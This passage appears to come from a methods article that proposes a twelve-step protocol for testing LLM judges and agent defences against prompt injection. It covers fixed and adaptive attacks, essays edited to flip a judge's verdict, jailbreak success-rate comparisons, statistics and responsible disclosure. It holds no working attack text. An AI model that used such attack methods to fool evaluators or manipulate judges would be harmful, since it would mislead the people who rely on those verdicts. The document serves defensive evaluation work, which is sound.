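Attacks still rarely succeeded against Progent, and three repeats gave similar results. But the researchers didn't try the adaptive text on the undefended agent, and they suspect that the text's softer wording made the agent less likely to obey. If the text would have failed without Progent too, we learn little about Progent from the 2.6%. One more column of results, for the adaptive text without Progent, would have shown whether it did. We can't learn anything about the defence from the email and calendar tasks either, because the fixed attack failed on them even without it. Leaving them out raises the three averages to about 39%, 6% and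 4%.

Progent also reduced the share of users' tasks that the agent completed under attack from 45% to 27%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. The researchers work for a company that builds security tools on this kind of defence. They call the result preliminary and haven't yet run the automated search in their protocol.

### Before the attacks

The protocol proposed here is for evaluators and has twelve steps. The first four come before any attack.

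1. State the decision and the threat model. The tester writes down what the verdicts will be used for, who might attack, and what result would change the plan. A school might let its judge pick prize-winning essays without a teacher only if the attack success rate is clearly below 10%. If the school sets the limit after seeing the result, it will be tempted to choose one that the judge has already met.

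2. Freeze the model version, the instructions, and the code that turns the model's reply into a verdict. In RobustJudge, Li and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B three published sets of judging instructions, and the same fixed attack succeeded in 0%, 7% and 73% of comparisons. A result for one set of instructions therefore doesn't carry over to another. The tester also needs a rule for replies that the code can't read, since counting them as wins for the attacker could greatly change the rate.

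3. Collect items whose correct verdicts don't come from the evaluator under test. They can come from people or from a calculation. The items should resemble those that the evaluator will see in use, including close contests. In RobustJudge, three fixed attacks succeeded about 70% of the time on summaries but only about 30% of the time on mathematics, reasoning and knowledge questions, though ordinary errors may explain some of that difference.

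4. Measure accuracy and noise without an attack. The tester sends every item several times and, for a pairwise judge, in both orders. This shows which verdicts an attack could reverse and how many would change by chance.

Freezing the design also keeps the tester from unconsciously fitting it to the results. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) reviewed 28 papers that appeared within nine days of Jev's release. At least seven used a design, metric or threshold that was chosen after results had been seen. In one, a series of redesigns raised the headline correlation from 0.576 to 0.797.

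### The attacks

5. Run fixed attacks first. They are cheap, they catch obvious faults, and they give the adaptive attacks something to beat. At least one should be a strong template fitted to the judging format, because a weak list makes adaptation look more important than it is.

6. Run several adaptive attacks against the whole pipeline, including any filters and any code that combines several verdicts. Pandya and colleagues broke a defence that had looked almost perfect under a less suitable search, so one failed search isn't enough. Each attack should get the same budget, as in the comparison by Ma and colleagues, and the tester should report success as a function of that budget, as Damianakis and Psounis do.

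7. Confirm that each attack works with the defence switched off. If the evaluator has no separate defence, the tester can use a judge with a planted weakness. An attack that fails this check can't count as evidence of robustness. For example, Ma and colleagues found that AgentDojo's fixed template succeeded only 0.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence.

### After the attacks

8. Review the successes to make sure that the correct verdict hasn't changed. Hu and colleagues used language models for this and compared the first reviewer's decisions on 52 edits with those of another model, Claude Opus 5.5. The two agreed 75% of the time, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.14. Kappa is 0 when two reviewers agree no more often than chance would produce, and 1 when they always agree. If both reviewers approve nearly everything, they will agree often even when neither can spot a bad edit. The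 stricter second review reached a kappa of 0.41, but the researchers had used the same 52 edits to adjust its instructions. People should therefore review at least a sample.

9. Test on held-out items. A developer who adjusts a judge on one set of essays needs another set to see whether the improvement is general. Li and colleagues adjusted their judge's instructions on Chinese-to-English translation and then tested them on five other translation directions. The tester should also try successful attack texts on new items, because a text that works on many essays is one that students can copy.

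10. Report the cost to honest users. This includes honest work that a filter rejects, marks that a defence changes, and added delay and expense.

11. Publish the items, the raw replies, the code and the failed attempts, with the exceptions discussed below. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, had to run new experiments to check published claims about jailbreaks because the existing logs weren't detailed enough.

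12. Retest after any change to the model, instructions, filters or code, and when a stronger attack appears. Tang and Zheng warn that a hosted model may change while keeping the same name.

Earlier papers already include most of these steps. Hu and colleagues come closest to a full protocol for an evaluator because they fixed the model version, audited the correct answers, measured noise, reviewed the edits and released the raw replies. They didn't test defences, and the protocol by Narisetty and colleagues is stronger there. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* reports adaptive attacks, held-out families of fixed attacks and task completion together. Tang and Zheng's 14-item checklist includes the exact version, the run date, repeated requests and confidence intervals, but nothing about attackers.

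None of these four papers requires a limit set in advance for a particular use, a fixed rule for handling unreadable replies, confirmation that every attack works without the defence, human review of the edits, or a retest after every change. These requirements are new proposals, although some companies already retest their models continually.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are fictional. A school wants a pairwise judge to choose winners in an essay competition. Teachers have agreed on the better essay in 400 pairs, five pairs for each of 80 essay questions. The judge compares each pair in both orders and counts as right only if it picks the better essay both times. It is right on 340 pairs, or 85%.

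An attack edits the weaker essay and succeeds if, in at least two of three fresh runs, the judge prefers that essay in both presentation orders. Ten fixed attacks together flip 14 of the 340 verdicts, or 4.1%. A search with up to 50 tries per pair flips 136. Teachers read the edited essays and decide that 20 of those 136 now deserve to win, which leaves 116 valid successes.

The school could divide 116 by two different totals. Leaving out the 20 pairs gives 116/320, or 36.3%. Counting them as failed attacks gives 116/340, or 34.1%. Both are defensible, but they rest on different assumptions. The search stopped on those 20 pairs as soon as the verdict changed, so nobody knows whether it would have found a valid attack with its remaining tries. The rate would be 34.1% if it had failed on all 20, and 136/340, or 40.0%, if it had succeeded on all of them. Leaving the pairs out amounts to assuming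 that it would have succeeded on them as often as on the other 320.

The school should report both rates, or reject the 20 edits and let the search continue until its budget runs out. It should also review some of the failed edits. If 20 of the failed edits had also changed the correct answer, leaving them out would raise the rate to 116/300, or 38.7%.

The choice can matter much more than it does here. Hu and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 46.3% on Jev when they excluded invalid edits, and 32.3% when they counted those edits as failures.

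### Confidence intervals

A different set of essays would have given a somewhat different rate, and a confidence interval shows roughly how different. The usual textbook formula, p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for small tests. If an attack succeeds on 0 of 40 items, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the tester had proved that the attack never works. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

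( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

where p is the measured rate, n is the number of items, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 0 of 40, it runs from 0% to 8.8%.

In the school's test, the interval for the fixed attacks is 2.5% to 6.8%, and for the search it is 31.2% to 41.7%. The school had set a limit of 10%, so the judge would have passed if the school had run only the fixed attacks.

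These intervals treat the pairs as independent, but the school has five pairs per question, and an argument that fools the judge on one pair will probably also work on others about the same question. If the correlation between results on the same question is 0.3, the correction used for related attack templates divides the sample size by 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The 320 pairs then provide about as much information as 145 independent ones, and the interval widens to 28.9%–44.3%.

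The correlation is hard to guess, so the school can use a bootstrap instead. A program draws at random 80 times from the 80 questions, allowing repeats, keeps all the pairs for each question drawn, and calculates the success rate. It repeats this a few thousand times and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the results. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples whole groups in this way.

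In JevAdvBench, changing the order of the evidence flipped 72% of 25 eligible decisions. A Wilson interval would run from 52% to 86%, but the questions came from only five scenarios, and Hu and colleagues got an interval from 33% to 100% by resampling whole scenarios. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. Of the 27 papers in Tang and Zheng's review that evaluated a model, 12 had neither confidence intervals nor significance tests for their main results.

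Narisetty and colleagues report an adaptive rate of 2.6% with a standard deviation of 0.04 percentage points across three runs. All three runs used the same 24 user tasks, so the small deviation shows that the result is repeatable but not what would happen with other tasks. An interval calculated across runs or across tasks also doesn't cover attacks that the tester didn't find.

### Comparing two versions on the same items

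Suppose the school rewrites the judge's instructions and repeats the whole test. The new version also judges the same 340 pairs correctly, and the number of valid flips falls from 116 to 98, a drop of 5.3 percentage points. If the school treats the two tests as separate samples, the 95% interval for the drop runs from −1.7 to 12.3 points, so the improvement could be due to chance.

The school knows more than this, because it used the same pairs both times:

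| | New version resists | New version flips |
|---|---|---|
| Old version resists | 216 | 8 |
| Old version flips | 26 | 90 |

Only the 34 pairs on which the results differ show which version is better, and 26 of those favour the new one. The paired interval is 2.0 to 8.6 points, which excludes zero. Miller explained the advantage of paired comparisons in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), and *A Calibrated Instrument* cites later work in which they were several times more powerful. (Here too, the school would need to resample whole questions to allow for related pairs.)

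Pairing also helps when comparing attacks. Hu and colleagues tested the first proposed edit and the full search on the same questions, so they could give an interval for the improvement itself, which was 30.1 points (25.6 to 34.7).

The search is partly random, so some of the 34 pairs might have changed even with the old instructions. To find out how many, the school can run the search twice on the same version. *A Calibrated Instrument* includes a similar null test, which compares two samples from one unchanged model. It also sets in advance how small a difference must be to count as no real change. A developer who wants to claim that an update did no harm needs such a limit, because a difference may fail to reach statistical significance only because the test was small.

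Comparing more versions produces more false alarms. Five versions make ten pairs, and if each comparison had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be about 40%. *evalci* offers Holm's correction, which tests the smallest of the ten p-values against 0.05/10, the next against 0.05/9, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

### A one-page report

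The table shows what the school would publish, using the fictional results above and a few more.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision and limit | Choose competition winners without a teacher if the attack success rate is clearly below 10% |
| Attacker | A student who can edit one essay and practise on a copy of the judge, seeing its verdict and confidence |
| System | Exact model version, date, instructions, filter and code for reading replies |
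| Items | 400 pairs from 80 questions, with the better essay agreed by teachers |
| Accuracy without an attack | 340 of 400: 85.0% (81.2% to 88.2%) |
| Noise floor | 5 flips in 1,020 repeats: 0.5% |
| Ten fixed attacks | 14 of 340: 4.1% (2.5% to 6.8%) |
| Search, invalid edits left out | 116 of 320: 36.3% (31.2% to 41.7%, or 28.9% to 44.3% allowing for related pairs) |
| Search, invalid edits as failures | 116 of 340: 34.1% (29.3% to 39.3%) |
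| Valid success by number of tries | 3% after 1, 17% after 10, 34% after 50 |
| Accuracy under attack, all pairs | 224 of 400: 56.0% |
| Check that the search works | Flipped 47 of 50 verdicts by a judge with a planted weakness |
| Review | Teachers rejected 20 of 136 successful edits |
| Held-out items | The best attack text flipped 9 of 60 new pairs |
| Cost to honest students | The filter rejected 6 of 200 honest essays |
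| Cost of the test | Up to 34,000 judge calls in the search, and 12 hours of teachers' time |
| Published material | Items, raw replies and code, but no working attack texts until the school has changed the judge |
| Next test | After any change, or within six months |

To calculate accuracy under attack, we assume that the judge stays wrong on the 60 pairs it already got wrong. This is the best figure for comparing this judge with another, because both would be scored on all 400 pairs.

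### What a result allows a tester to claim

A tester's claim should name the attack, the budget and the items, as in these examples:

| Result | Supported claim | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks rarely work | "These ten attacks flipped 4.1% of correct verdicts." | "The judge resists prompt injection." |
| A search finds nothing, but the same search works without the defence | "This search found no attack on 60 pairs within 50 tries each. It flipped 48 of the 60 without the defence." | "The judge is secure." |
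| A search finds nothing on any version | "The test did not measure robustness to adaptive attacks." | "Adaptive attacks also failed." |
| A search often works | "An attacker with these 50 tries can reverse about a third of correct verdicts." | "A third of cheating students will succeed." |
| Attack texts from another model rarely work | "These texts did not transfer." | "An attacker without access to the judge will fail." |

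When their adaptive attack earned no reward for most combinations of model and defence, Dhouib and colleagues followed the third row and claimed robustness only to fixed attacks.

### Does it cost too much?

The school's search needs at most 340 × 50 × 2 = 34,000 judge calls, or $340 at one cent each. Reading the 136 successful edits takes perhaps seven hours, at three minutes each. A company that screens thousands of job applicants can easily do this, but a volunteer who maintains an open-source filter may not have the time.

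A smaller version could use 60 pairs that the judge gets right, each from a different question so that no two pairs are related. The team runs a few strong fixed attacks, then one search in which a language model rewrites the text up to 20 times and receives the result after each attempt. The search makes up to 2,400 calls, which would cost $24. One person reads every successful edit, and the team repeats the search on ten pairs with the defence off.

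If 20 of the 60 verdicts flip, the interval is 23% to 46%, which is enough to show a serious weakness. If none flip, the upper limit is 6%, though only for that search. The team can't reliably detect a small improvement with so few pairs, and it should say so. It can leave out the extra searches and the held-out items, but it shouldn't skip the review, the check that the search works, or the repeats without an attack, because it needs them to interpret the result.

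A short search can still find serious problems. Ma and colleagues exposed PIGuard's weakness with six rounds per target. Tang and Zheng suggest a short reporting card for typed decision models. It would include the exact version and run date, the difficulty of the test, two simple baselines, intervals from repeated runs, a check of the probabilities on held-out data, and a frozen threshold if the service uses one.

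The savings are smaller for a pipeline that is slow or uses several models per verdict. For such a pipeline, the team can search on a copy that takes less compute to run and try only the best texts on the real system. This is a transfer test, so a failed attack is weaker evidence of robustness than if the team had searched on the real system.

### Does it arm attackers?

In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin and colleagues argue that weak tests can miss vulnerabilities and give a false sense of security, while stronger attackers can find those vulnerabilities before anyone is harmed. They ran all their experiments in the closed environments of public benchmarks. Their argument is a good reason to run the test, but it doesn't settle what to publish afterwards.

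A tester can usually publish the test items, success rates, budgets and general types of attack without releasing working attack texts. If an attack works on a live service, the tester should give the operator the details before publishing and allow time to respond. Li and colleagues shared their findings with the team behind PAI-Judge. The organisers of the public competition on agent attacks went further and published only attacks that had failed on every closed model.

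Withholding texts makes the results harder to check, because outsiders can't see whether the edits left the correct answer unchanged. Independent reviewers could examine the texts in confidence. Publishing texts helps attackers and also lets developers fit their defences to the published examples. Ma and colleagues released a library of optimised injections along with the program that writes them. The library will gradually become another fixed test, but the program can keep producing new attacks.

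Keeping attack examples secret also protects some evaluators more than others. It is worth withholding a strange string of tokens that took thousands of queries to find, but withholding a confident, flawed argument offers little protection because any student could write one.

### Are the scores hard to compare?

Adaptive attack success rates are hard to compare across laboratories. If one laboratory reports 36% and another reports 20%, the second may have a better judge or a worse attacker. A fixed list of attacks at least gives everyone the same test.

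But rates from the same list can also mislead. Chouldechova and colleagues say ASRs can be compared only if they measure comparable quantities and the measurements are valid. They found well-known studies that compared rates measuring different quantities. One reported that its jailbreak succeeded on 89% of requests to a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for an older attack. But the new method had 392 attempts at each request, while the older one had only one. With 392 independent attempts, an attack that works 1% of the time would succeed at least once on 98% of requests.

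They also sent each of 160 supposedly harmful requests to another Llama 2 model 50 times, without any attack. At a setting that makes the answers very random, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in the study that supplied the requests had reached 88%, though with a different grader. Some of the requests, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, weren't harmful.

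The second condition can fail even when everyone uses the same grader. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems on which an attack actually succeeds half the time. The grader judges 80% of each system's replies correctly, but it makes more false alarms on one and misses more successes on the other, so the reported success rates are 60% and 46%. They also cite a study in which Claude Haiku looked safer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet with one grader (24% against 40%) and less safe with another (64% against 36%).

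To compare two judges fairly, a tester should give both the same items, attacker knowledge, budget and definition of success, and check the reviewers' errors separately for each judge. The attacker should run the same search from scratch on each judge, because reusing texts found on the first would only test a transfer attack on the second. Even then, the search may suit one judge better, which is another reason to use several searches. Publishing the fixed-attack rate beside the adaptive one gives laboratories a common reference point.

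A tester who only wants to find weaknesses doesn't need comparable scores. One confirmed attack shows that a weakness exists, and the developer can start fixing it before anyone has measured how common it is.
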